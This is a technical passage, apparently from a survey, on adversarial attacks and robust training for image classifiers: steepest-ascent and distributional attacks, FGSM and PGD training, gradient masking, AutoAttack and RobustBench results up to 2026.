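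Under the maximum norm, there may be several steepest paths. In a mirror image of Weigand and colleagues' example, the input has two pixels and the loss equals the first pixel, x₁. Starting from (0, 0), the paths (t, 0) and (t, t) are both steepest, because moving the second pixel doesn't affect the loss or limit how far the first pixel can move. An attacker who moved the second pixel only when n was odd would follow one path for even n and the other for odd n, so the sequence would not converge.

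Both paths reach the same loss in this example, but steepest paths can also reach different losses. Suppose we add the term x₂²m² to the loss, where m = max(x₁ − 0.5, 0). Both paths are still steepest, yet at t = 1 the loss is 1 on the first and 1.25 on the second. An implementation that takes the sign of zero to be zero follows the first path and finds the weaker attack. A random start, as in PGD, would almost certainly break the tie. Such ties don't occur under the Euclidean norm, because the steepest direction is unique wherever the gradient is not zero.

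### Clipping at the edge of the budget

Attackers usually run PGD for longer than it takes to reach the edge of the budget, and clip the perturbation after each step. Under the maximum norm, stepping and clipping gives the best point that lies both within one step of the current position and within the budget. This is because each pixel has its own allowed interval, so clipping one pixel doesn't change the best value of any other. Weigand and colleagues therefore extend the convergence theorem to the clipped attack under the maximum norm, for any running time. The same reasoning covers the requirement that pixel values lie between 0 and 1, since that limit also applies to each pixel separately.

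Under the Euclidean norm, by contrast, taking a gradient step and rescaling the result to fit the budget can miss the best point within reach. Suppose the budget is 1, the current perturbation is (1, 0), the gradient is (0.8, 0.6) and the step length is 0.1. The step leads to (1.08, 0.06), and rescaling this to length 1 gives about (0.998, 0.055), which raises the loss by 0.032 to first order. The point (0.995, 0.100) is also within the budget and within 0.1 of the current perturbation, but it raises the loss by 0.056. Rescaling removes the part of the step that pointed out of the budget, while the best move uses the full step length along the edge. Under the maximum norm, with the same budget, gradient and step length, the sign step leads to (1.1, 0.1) and clipping gives (1, 0.1), which is the best point available.

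With short steps, the Euclidean attack follows the same route along the edge as the steepest path, but more slowly. An attacker can make up for this by taking more steps, so the failure is more a gap in the theorem than a weakness of Euclidean PGD.

### Moving a whole distribution

The same idea applies to a distribution that changes over time, tracing a curve of distributions. Its speed is the rate at which it moves in W_∞ distance, and this speed is limited to one. The curve is steepest if the average loss rises as fast as this limit allows. Weigand and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when all inputs, except a set of probability zero, follow steepest paths of their own.

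A limit on W_∞ speed applies to each input separately, so slowing one input down doesn't let another go faster. The average loss can rise no faster than the average of ‖g‖\*, and it rises that fast only if the loss at almost every input rises at its own maximum rate. The proof represents the motion as a probability distribution over entire paths, which allows two inputs to pass through the same point, or the probability at one input to split between two equally steep paths.

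Weigand and colleagues keep the distribution within the budget by stopping the motion at time ε. They suspect, but have not proved, that a version with clipping, which could run for longer, has the same property. Even at time ε, the steepest curve may not have reached the worst distribution within W_∞ distance ε, for the same reason that a single input can stop at a local maximum of the loss that is not the highest.

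The gradient flow of the average loss in W_2 also moves each input independently, but with a velocity equal to the loss gradient at that input. In the earlier example of two inputs whose gradients have norms 1 and 3, the second moves three times as fast. Similarly, the attacker with a shared budget and p = 2 moves the second input three times as far. The inputs are linked only by the stopping time, which must be early enough to keep the whole distribution within budget.

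### The Distributionally Adversarial Attack

In *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018) argue that PGD attacks each input separately although the goal is to raise the average loss over a distribution, so they wanted the inputs to influence one another. Their objective is the average loss plus c times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the attacked distribution from a reference distribution. The reference stands in for the original data, and its density is proportional to e^(−loss). The divergence term rewards the attacker for moving the distribution away from the data.

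Nobody can compute this flow exactly, so the attack represents the distribution by a batch of M images, usually 100 to 200. In one of its two versions, image i moves according to the sign of

g_i + (c/M) Σ_j [K_ij g_j + (2/h) K_ij (x_i − x_j)]

where g_j is the loss gradient at image j and K_ij = e^(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/h) measures how close images i and j are. The first term in the brackets lets an image borrow the gradients of its neighbours. The second pushes it away from them. After each step, the attack clips every image to its own fixed budget under the maximum norm. With c = 0 or a batch of one image, it is the same as PGD.

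The second term in the brackets, which pushes the images apart, has the wrong sign for the stated objective. A distribution concentrated on a few points is further from the reference in Kullback–Leibler divergence than a spread-out one, so increasing the divergence would pull the images together. The repulsion makes more sense as a heuristic for exploring different regions.

Any one neighbour also has little influence. Zheng and colleagues set h so that two images at the median distance have K_ij = 1/M, which is 0.005 for a batch of 200. The neighbours can still matter where an image's own gradient is nearly zero, because the attack uses only the sign of the total.

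The equivalence theorem shows that attacking each input separately gives the worst distribution under a fixed budget, so treating inputs independently is not in itself a limitation of PGD. Sharing gradients between inputs can help only because PGD sometimes misses the worst point. Zheng and colleagues report small improvements over PGD, which is consistent with this.

### Learning the flow as a network

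PGD has to run again for every new image. In *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) instead train neural networks to represent the attack map. They replace the limit on W_2 with a penalty and build the map from a sequence of network blocks, trained one after another. Each block moves the data a little further, much as each PGD step moves an image.

One objection to the usual worst-case distributions is that they sit on a finite set of points and don't show where an input outside the training set should go. Some methods also find these distributions by solving a linear programme whose number of variables grows with the square of the number of examples, which means about 25 million variables for 5,000 handwritten digits. Attacks that treat each input separately avoid this computation, but they also give no rule for new inputs.

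Xu and colleagues assume that the data distribution has a density, which a finite dataset does not have. Their map is continuous and invertible, while the best attack often is neither. If two nearby inputs lie on either side of a valley in the loss, the best attack may send them to different peaks, which a continuous map can do only by stretching the space between them. The best attack may also send two inputs to exactly the same point, which an invertible map can't do.

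### Wasted movement

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ask which maps could maximise Sinha and colleagues' penalised objective, which is the average loss minus γ times the average squared distance the inputs move.

Suppose T sends x to z and x′ to z′. The pair passes the test for cyclical monotonicity if exchanging the destinations would not reduce the total squared distance:

‖z − x‖² + ‖z′ − x′‖² ≤ ‖z′ − x‖² + ‖z − x′‖²

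Multiplying out gives the equivalent condition (z − z′)·(x − x′) ≥ 0. On a line, this means the map keeps the two inputs in order. A map is cyclically monotone if no reassignment of any number of attacked points lowers the total.

An attack can be inefficient transport even if no two inputs would save distance by swapping destinations. For example, an attack might rotate three inputs at the corners of an equilateral triangle by 80° about its centre. Swapping any two destinations would increase the total distance, but each attacked point is only 40° from the next corner, so reassigning each destination to that corner would shorten all three moves.

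An optimal attack map is always cyclically monotone. Exchanging destinations among inputs leaves the set of attacked points and the average loss unchanged. If the exchange reduced the total squared distance, it would improve the attacker's objective, so the original map would not be optimal. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' proof requires neither a density nor a concave objective, and it holds for every positive γ. Cyclical monotonicity is necessary but not sufficient for optimality, since a map that leaves every input in place also satisfies it.

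The argument requires that the loss at a point not depend on which input is moved there, so with fixed labels it applies only within a class. Suppose an input at 0.05 belongs to class +1, an input at −0.05 belongs to class −1, and a linear classifier predicts the sign. The best attack moves the first input down and the second up. If they pass each other, exchanging their destinations would reduce the distance moved, but both inputs would then be classified correctly.

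### How separate ascent goes wrong

Sinha and colleagues attack each input separately, using gradient ascent from x on the loss minus the penalty. When γ is low, the ascent can stop at a local maximum.

In one dimension, the resulting map is still monotone, because two inputs would have to meet before they could swap order. At the meeting point, the loss has the same gradient for both, but the penalty pulls each towards its own starting point, so they separate again in their original order. With discrete steps, the result holds if the steps are short enough.

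In two dimensions the inputs can go around each other. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues construct a loss with two long, narrow hills:

L(z) = 200 e^(−(z₁ − 6)²/64 − (z₂ − 2)²) + 500 e^(−(z₁ + 6)²/64 − (z₂ + 2)²)

Input A starts at (−1, 1) and input B at (1, −1), with γ = 3. After 8,000 steps of size 0.001, A has reached (2.17, 1.98) on the lower hill and B has reached (−3.96, −2.00) on the higher one. The inner product in the two-point test is about −4.3, so the map is not cyclically monotone. The attacker's objective at each combination of input and destination is:

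| Input | At A's destination | At B's destination |
|---|---|---|
| A | 126 | 415 |
| B | 128 | 392 |

The map found by gradient ascent has an average objective of 259. Exchanging the destinations raises it to 272 without changing the attacked distribution.

The Monge gap measures this waste as the average squared distance that the map moves inputs, minus the squared W_2 distance between the original and attacked distributions. Here the map moves inputs an average squared distance of 18.3, and the optimal transport plan needs only 14.0, so the gap is 4.3. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that the map's objective falls short of the optimum by at least γ times the Monge gap, because the attacker could use the optimal transport plan to produce the same distribution with the same average loss. The bound here is about 13, which equals the amount the exchange recovers.

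The full shortfall is much larger, at 147 points. Sending both inputs to B's destination gives an average of about 403, and the optimum is about 405. Waste accounts for roughly 13 points of the shortfall, and most of the rest comes from A moving toward the wrong local maximum. A map with a Monge gap of zero can therefore still be a poor attack.

The shortfall also matters for training. When the loss is convex in the model's weights, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues bound how far projected gradient descent ends from the best robust model. The bound has one term that shrinks as the number of training steps grows and another, equal to the average shortfall of the attacks used in training, that more steps don't reduce. Neural networks don't meet the convexity condition, but the researchers expect something similar to hold near local minima.

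### Sharing destinations within a batch

Their first remedy, multi-start particle ascent, lets inputs use each other's discoveries:

1. Take a batch of B inputs and start each attacked point at its own input.
2. For each input, compare all the attacked points in the batch and choose the one with the highest loss minus penalty for that input.
3. Improve every attacked point by a fixed number of gradient steps on its input's objective.
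4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for several rounds, then do step 2 once more.

Several inputs may share a destination. In the two-hill example, A would switch to B's hill and then climb to about (−4.58, −1.98), raising its objective from 126 to 419. The final reassignment guarantees that no input in a batch would have a higher objective at another input's destination. The map is then cyclically monotone on that batch, provided the labels agree.

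If each ascent runs until it converges and the loss is sufficiently smooth, the procedure stops after finitely many rounds. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also prove that, for any penalty γ, the probability of finding a nearly optimal map approaches one as the batch grows, whereas Sinha and colleagues' method is restricted to large penalties. But the theorem assumes that inputs come from a distribution with positive density everywhere, so that a growing batch eventually includes a good starting point for every input. Photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and a batch of a few hundred would cover little of a space with 3,072 dimensions.

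Reassignment requires B² comparisons per round for a batch of B images, or 16,384 for a batch of 128. The classifier has to process each attacked image only once, though, because its scores give the loss for every label. The method also produces no map for images outside the batch.

### The gradient of a convex network

The second remedy uses a network that can represent only cyclically monotone maps. Rockafellar proved that these are exactly the maps given by gradients of convex functions, or by subgradients where the function has kinks. On a line, for example, the derivative of a convex function never decreases, so using it as the map keeps points in order.

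The optimal attack has this form however irregular the loss is. Recall that φ_γ(x, y) is the highest value of the loss minus the penalty that an attacker can reach from x. Expanding the squared distance gives

φ_γ(x, y) + γ‖x‖² = max over z of [L(z, y) − γ‖z‖² + 2γ z·x]

For each fixed z, the expression in brackets is a linear function of x plus a constant. The maximum of such functions is convex, and its gradient is 2γ times the best z. Dividing the left-hand side by 2γ gives a convex function whose gradient is the attack map. This function depends on the label, so a convex network whose only input is the image cannot represent the optimal attack on all classes at once. Either the network needs the label as an extra input, or each class needs its own network.

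Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use an input-convex neural network, which outputs a single number that is a convex function of the input x. The weights from each hidden layer to the next are positive, and the activation functions are convex and never decrease, which preserves convexity from layer to layer. A quadratic term in the last layer helps to keep the network's gradient close to x at the start of training, so that the attack barely changes the image at first. Training alternates between several steps that strengthen the attack map and one step that improves the classifier.

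The trained map can perturb new images without the search that multi-start particle ascent requires. Unlike Xu and colleagues' map, it can't move images unnecessarily within a class, and it doesn't require the data to have a density. But because the same network perturbs every image, it may miss perturbations that a separate search for each image would find. Input-convex networks are also hard to train, because their positive weights make the signals between layers unstable unless the starting weights are chosen carefully.

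### Why waste doesn't matter under a fixed budget

The argument about waste applies to attackers who are penalized for squared distance. It also applies to a shared budget with p = 2, because an attacker who produces the same distribution with a plan that uses less of the budget can use the rest elsewhere.

An attacker with a fixed budget does not benefit from reducing the distance that inputs move. In the earlier example where T swaps the inputs at 0 and 1, a budget of 1 allows both moves without penalty, and undoing them would leave the average loss unchanged. Reassigning destinations to reduce the total squared distance can even push an input over the budget. For example, two inputs might each move by 1, while exchanging their destinations would give distances of 1.2 and 0.5. The exchange would reduce the total squared distance from 2 to 1.69, but one input would exceed a budget of 1.

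PGD under a fixed budget can therefore violate cyclical monotonicity without being a weaker attack. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues criticise standard adversarial training for wasting movement, but their proof covers separate ascent on the penalised objective. They also test the trained classifiers against fixed-budget attacks, but the Monge gap bound does not imply anything about robust accuracy under those attacks.

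## Experiments with the same budget for every input

Researchers have tested the fixed-budget attacker more than any other, mostly with white-box attacks.

### The first FGSM results

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on MNIST with a budget of 0.25 in the maximum norm, on pixel values from 0 to 1. A softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. A system that rejected only uncertain predictions would have accepted most of these errors. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them after the attack.

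On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the images at a budget of 0.1. Goodfellow's team had preprocessed the images, so this budget is not comparable with modern ones such as 8/255.

They then trained a maxout network on an equal mixture of two losses, one on the original digits and one on their FGSM versions. They recomputed the FGSM versions as the weights changed. The error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. In a larger network, this training also reduced the error on unaltered digits from 1.14% to 0.78%. As a control, they trained a network on digits with 0.25 added to or subtracted from each pixel at random. It still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM digits, which fits the Gaussian example, where random noise had little effect on a linear classifier.

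These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* points out that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best perturbation. The 17.9% therefore measures how well the network resisted the same one-step attack it had trained on.

### One-step training on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tried the same defence on ImageNet and tested it with stronger attacks. They trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on 50 machines, replacing half of the 32 images in each batch with attacked versions. Their one-step attack lowers the loss for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They drew a new ε for every image, because networks trained at a single ε were robust only to attacks at that ε.

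The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, with ε in levels out of 255. Without an attack, both networks got about 78% right.

| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Ordinary | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| One step | Adversarial | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Many steps | Ordinary | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Many steps | Adversarial | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

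At ε = 8, the adversarially trained network looks almost immune to the one-step attack, but it classifies only 3.0% of images correctly under the iterated one. On the ordinary network, the one-step attack caused fewer errors at 16 levels than at 4. A perfect attacker can't do worse with a larger budget, since every perturbation within 4 levels is also within 16, so the one-step attack must have stepped past adversarial examples closer to the image.

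The attacker's objective mattered as much as the number of steps. At ε = 8, the ordinary network's accuracy was 26.4% under an iterated attack that raised the loss for the true label, and 1.8% under the attack that aimed at the least likely class.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated attacks, which took far more computation and brought no benefit. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

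### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples, it classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. They attributed this to FGSM's use of the true label to compute its gradient. The attack makes a simple, predictable change based on that label, so the perturbation carries information about the answer. In a two-class linear problem, for example, FGSM adds one fixed pattern to every image of the first class and subtracts it from every image of the second. A network that learns to detect the pattern can give the right label regardless of what the image shows.

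"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" defines a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies it when the attack does not use that label. The paper reports 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits for the 2014 MNIST network at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed the leak because the attack caused many more errors than the leak prevented.

Kurakin and colleagues recommend against using FGSM with true labels to measure robustness. A one-step attack can use the model's own prediction instead. Label leaking also disappears when the attack takes many steps, probably because its perturbations are more varied and harder for the model to recognise.

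### Training on PGD

A year later, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reported success with training on iterated attacks for smaller images. Each update attacks the current batch with PGD, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. The best MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy against the paper's strongest attacks. The CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy at ε = 8/255. The networks had to be large because resisting the attack takes much more capacity than classifying clean images.

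The paper's 100,000 random restarts per image gave tightly clustered losses, but the runs did not all end at the same point. Perturbations from different runs were nearly orthogonal, and their end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget. Along the line between two end points, the loss dipped but stayed far above its value at a random point. An image therefore has many separate adversarial examples of similar strength, and PGD only has to find one.

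The paper concedes that an isolated point with a much higher loss could still exist. In later tests, restarts had some effect on accuracy, even if they hardly changed the loss. In *ME-Net* (2019), more restarts of 100-step PGD lowered the accuracy of a network trained this way from 43.8% to 41.9%, counting an image as robust only if every run failed. When the worst loss is close to the point at which the prediction changes, a small increase is enough to cause an error.

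RobustBench lists the original CIFAR-10 network at 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than two points below its 2017 figure, and few other defences from that period have lost so little accuracy.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with ten PGD steps needs eleven gradient computations per batch, ten for the attack and one for the weights. FGSM training needs only two, so researchers kept trying to make it work. During FGSM training, accuracy often rises at first under both FGSM and PGD attacks. Then, within a single pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD can fall to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this failure "catastrophic overfitting" in their 2020 paper *Fast is better than free*.

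FGSM training checks the loss only at the end of one long step, so a model can lower that loss without becoming robust. For example, if moving a pixel by v changes the loss by 4v − 40v² and ε = 0.1, FGSM moves to v = 0.1, where the loss is the same as at the start, and training has nothing to correct. The loss is 0.1 higher at v = 0.05, and PGD with short steps finds this peak.

Wong, Rice and Kolter started FGSM from a random point within the budget, took a step of 1.25ε, and clipped the result. They also checked accuracy under PGD on some training images and stopped training if it collapsed. With this method, one-step training came close to PGD training. Their CIFAR-10 network is smaller than the 2017 network but has nearly the same robust accuracy on RobustBench (43.21% versus 44.04%).

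Later in 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that the random start does not prevent the collapse at larger budgets and helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller. With a uniformly random start and a step of 1.25ε, a pixel ends up 0.86ε from its original value on average. In the example above, the loss at that distance is 0.05 higher than at the start, so at least part of the peak can show up in training.

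"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" traces the collapse of FGSM training to a loss that curves so strongly within the budget that the gradient at the image no longer indicates where the loss is high. Even a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters can fail this way. The paper's fix, GradAlign, penalizes differences in direction between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point during training. This keeps the loss close enough to linear for FGSM to remain a good attack, but it slows training because the penalty itself depends on gradients. The paper's CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 43.93%.

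In 2022, de Jorge and colleagues introduced a fix called N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise to the image before the FGSM step and does not clip the result to the budget. It matched or beat GradAlign with about a third of the computation.

### Gradient masking

After catastrophic overfitting, there are still adversarial examples within the budget, but a step along the gradient at the image misses them. This is one form of gradient masking. An even simpler form comes from rescaling the weights. The earlier logistic regression classifier had weights (2, −1, 0.5) and an input with a margin of 0.3, which put the decision boundary 0.086 away in the maximum norm. Multiplying all the weights by 1,000 raises the margin to 300 and leaves the boundary where it was. But the probability of the true label is now so close to 1 that standard precision rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy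 becomes zero. FGSM and PGD started at the input therefore don't move, although an attacker who differentiates the score instead of the loss finds the adversarial example immediately.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted at that year's ICLR conference. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they reported that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets that the defenders had chosen. PGD training was one of the two that did not rely on masking.

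They sorted the masked defences by what goes wrong with the gradient, and attacked each type differently:

- Some defences process the image in a way that has no useful derivative. Rounding pixel values, for instance, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the defence normally to get the prediction, but replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This method is known as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
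- Other defences make random changes to the image or the network, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Defences that run a long chain of computations, such as a repeated search for a cleaner image, can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem to avoid differentiating through the whole chain.

The results of standard attacks can also indicate gradient masking. On a model with useful gradients, an iterated attack should do better than a single-step attack, a white-box attack should do better than one computed on another model, and an unlimited budget should reduce accuracy to zero. If any of these does not hold, the attack is probably missing adversarial examples.

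### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Designing an attack for each defence takes time, and defenders who test their own work have little incentive to make the attack as strong as possible. Croce and Hein therefore released AutoAttack in 2020. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

The first is Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with long steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far, so the user doesn't have to choose a step size. The second is Auto-PGD on a targeted version of the difference of logits ratio, which tries likely wrong labels one at a time. The scaling trick described above doesn't work against this loss. The third is a targeted version of the fast adaptive boundary attack, a minimum-distance attack. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so zero or misleading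 gradients don't affect it. It changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that help.

The package that Croce and colleagues distribute with RobustBench includes a small example with a network from 2019 and 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classifies 46 of the unaltered images correctly. An ordinary PGD attack leaves a robust accuracy of 58%. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy breaks 19 of the 46, and Auto-PGD on the logits ratio breaks one of the remaining 27, which leaves 52%. On the full test set, the network's robust accuracy against all four attacks together is 59.53%. An estimate from 50 images has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the full attack is weaker.

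According to a large study that Croce and colleagues cite, AutoAttack gave more reliable results than almost all the evaluations in the original papers. Four of the trained defences on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list have a robust accuracy below 1.5%, and one of them has exactly zero, the same as a network with no defence.

A fixed set of attacks can't overcome every kind of masking. RobustBench therefore generally excludes defences that have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimisation loop for each prediction, unless they come with a proof. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy reported for each.

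### Robust accuracies in 2026

In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% with a budget of 8/255, and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), so the record had stood for almost two years. They trained a very large convolutional network on the original data and 300 million synthetic images. The record had been about 66% in late 2020 and 71% in 2023.

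*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* observes that the best models are often very large and trained by industrial laboratories with big computing budgets. But size doesn't explain all of the gains. A network that scored 70.69% in 2023 has the same architecture and size as the record holder of late 2020, and it was trained on 50 million synthetic images. Scaling laws in *Adversarial Robustness Limits* predict that current methods would level off near 90% even with infinite computing power. This is an extrapolation, and a better method could exceed that limit.

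In May 2026, the highest accuracy under attack among RobustBench's downloadable ImageNet models was 59.68% at 4/255. That model, from *MIMIR* (2023), had 78.62% accuracy on unaltered images. Its developers first hid 75% of each image and trained the network to predict the missing part, then trained it adversarially. The second model on the list had 59.56% accuracy under attack, a difference of six images out of the 5,000 RobustBench uses to test ImageNet models. The best ResNet-50 from 2019 had 29.22%, and an undefended ResNet-50 had zero.

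Robust models used to be clearly less accurate on unaltered images. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, averaged this accuracy over 66 defended CIFAR-10 models, mostly from earlier years, and got 87.72%, against 94.02% for 12 undefended ones. For ImageNet, the averages were 71.66% and 75.78%. The current CIFAR-10 leader is only about one point below RobustBench's undefended network, though it is a far larger model and was trained on much more data.

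### Reinforcement learning as a defence

Some recent defences disturb the attacker's gradients on purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with reinforcement learning. During training, the network draws a class at random, partly according to its own probabilities and partly by pure chance, and a correct class is made more likely. They compared these networks with ones trained on cross-entropy, with and without adversarial training.

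The table gives the accuracy of a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Training | PGD | Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.00 | 15.42 | 11.6 |
| Reinforcement | 55.77 | 16.71 | 11.96 |
| Ordinary, adversarial | 4.96 | 24.87 | 19.55 |
| Reinforcement, adversarial | 48.63 | 36.27 | 32.41 |

The PGD figure for reinforcement learning alone is suspicious because the budget was 7.0 in the Euclidean norm, 14 times the usual 0.5, and even the best model on RobustBench reaches only 85% accuracy at 0.5. Under the other two attacks, the advantage over ordinary training shrinks to about one percentage point or less. Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them, which is gradient masking. The ordinary network does better under Auto-PGD than under plain PGD, so the budgets probably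 differ and the columns aren't comparable with each other.

The gradient measurements show why plain PGD fails on the network trained by reward. Gradients at successive steps have a cosine similarity of about −0.2, compared with about 0.8 on the ordinary network, so each step tends to undo part of the one before. The gradients are also only about a sixth as long as on the ordinary network. Steps that keep reversing are often too long for the curvature of the loss. This may be why Auto-PGD, which shrinks its steps, works much better. The reward-trained networks also went through the training data 2,000 times instead of 100, so some of the effect could come from longer training rather than reinforcement learning.

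Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gives a more durable gain. The combined network beats ordinary adversarial training by about 11 percentage points under Auto-PGD and 13 under Square Attack. Since Square Attack uses no gradients, the gain can't come from disturbed gradients alone. But Zou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet designed an attack specifically for this defence. Their baseline is also weak, because its adversarial training used FGSM with a budget of only 3/255.

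### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

An image that survives AutoAttack may still fall to a stronger attack. RobustBench records several cases in which someone found one:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE, 2021 | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-winners-take-all, 2020 | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse modifies the internal features of an already trained network, here the one that leads the CIFAR-10 list. It would have ranked first under AutoAttack alone, but Auto-PGD combined with BPDA lowered it to second, below the unmodified network. The neural ODE defence processes the image with a differential equation, and an attack computed on its underlying network caused the errors beyond those AutoAttack found. K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest signals in each layer, which makes gradients change abruptly, and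 30 restarts of Square Attack caused most of its additional errors.

A proof can give a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy. One small network on the CIFAR-10 list has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack leaves it with 32.64%, so a better attack could lower that figure by at most 0.4 percentage points. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. RobustBench lists no such lower bound for the leading models, and their true robust accuracy could be well below the figures above.

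Even an exact figure would apply only to one norm and one budget. In another of the package's examples, Croce and colleagues test four CIFAR-10 networks on images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended network gets 74.4% right, while the three adversarially trained networks get between 22.0% and 38.8%, although they are far more robust at 8/255. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average over the whole set of artificial corruptions.

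The budget can also be large enough to make some labels invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues tested people on attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of the images no longer matched their original labels, so a model marked wrong on them may have correctly identified what they now showed.

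## Experiments with attackers that act on the whole distribution

Sharing one budget across all inputs makes attacks on image classifiers much stronger if the attacker uses a suitable loss. It is less certain that training on such attacks works better than other adversarial training, because most of the training experiments also change the loss, the amount of computation or the way the attacker searches.

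### RobustBench models under a shared budget

Bai and colleagues attacked about 60 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench under the maximum norm and about 20 under the Euclidean norm. The shared budget had p = 2, and each attack took 50 steps. The table gives the networks' average accuracy under attack, in percent, with AutoAttack for comparison.

| Attack | Budget | 8/255, maximum norm | 0.5, Euclidean norm |
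|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Fixed | 57.66 | 75.78 |
| Cross-entropy | Shared | 61.32 | 74.62 |
| Logits ratio | Shared | 79.00 | 78.69 |
| Rectified logits ratio | Shared | 45.46 | 61.69 |

With the rectified loss, the shared budget lowers the networks' accuracy by another 12 percentage points under the maximum norm and 14 under the Euclidean norm. The true difference is probably larger, because AutoAttack combines four attacks and the shared-budget attacker used only one.

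The other two losses make the shared-budget attacker look weaker than the fixed-budget one in three of the four cases, although a perfect attacker could never do worse with a shared budget. Both losses waste distance on images the network already misclassifies. The logits ratio may do worst because it divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Its gradient therefore tends to be large where the top scores are close together, which is often where the network is already wrong. Rectifying the logits ratio lowers accuracy by 33.5 points at 8/255, far more than the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of budget.

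An image that withstands every perturbation within 8/255 can fail only if the attacker moves it further. Unless AutoAttack missed many adversarial examples, the attacker must therefore have moved at least 12% of the images by more than 8 levels out of 255. Even if those 12% used the entire budget, their root mean square perturbation would be 8/√0.122, or about 23 levels. Most photographs would probably still be recognisable, but some may no longer match their labels.

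The shared budget also changes how the networks rank. The 2023 network's accuracy falls from 70.69% under AutoAttack to 55.17%, while that of a 2021 network falls only from 66.11% to 59.34%. A 2020 network is about eight points more accurate than the GradAlign network under the fixed budget (51.56% against 43.93%) but about eight points less accurate under the shared one (29.66% against 37.86%). The shared-budget attacker does extra damage to a network when the images that survive the fixed-budget attack lie only slightly more than 8/255 from a misclassified input.

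### Fast bounds on accuracy

For the largest networks, AutoAttack took nearly 40 minutes to process 100 images. Bai and colleagues also derived upper and lower bounds on accuracy under attack that take about 1.5 seconds to compute. The upper bound is the accuracy that remains after a one-step attack.

The lower bound comes from the first-order estimate of how much an attack can raise the average loss. If correct predictions have an average loss of 0.2 and wrong ones an average of 2.2, each new error should add about 2 to the total. An attack that raises the average loss by 0.1 could then lower accuracy by at most five percentage points. This assumes that new errors typically have the same loss as old ones. With cross-entropy, an image just past the decision boundary has a lower loss than a typical error, so the attacker may be able to cause more errors than the bound allows. Bai and colleagues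 exclude this case by assuming that successful attacks are rare, which is reasonable only for small budgets.

The bounds were close at small fixed budgets. One network from 2019 kept 86.8% of its original accuracy at 4/255, and the bounds were 85.4% and 89.2%. The bounds were much looser under a shared budget. At 1/255 the same network kept 95.8%, with bounds of 84.2% and 97.6%.

At a fixed budget of 8/255, the lower bound for some networks was higher than their accuracy under AutoAttack, which is impossible for a valid bound. The first-order formula behind the bounds underestimates the worst loss at this budget, although Bai and colleagues call the bounds certified. An attack with 5 or 50 steps estimates the worst loss better, but takes 5 or 50 times the computation. Even then, the attack may miss the worst loss, and the "lower bound" would again be too high.

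### Fine-tuning on shared-budget attacks

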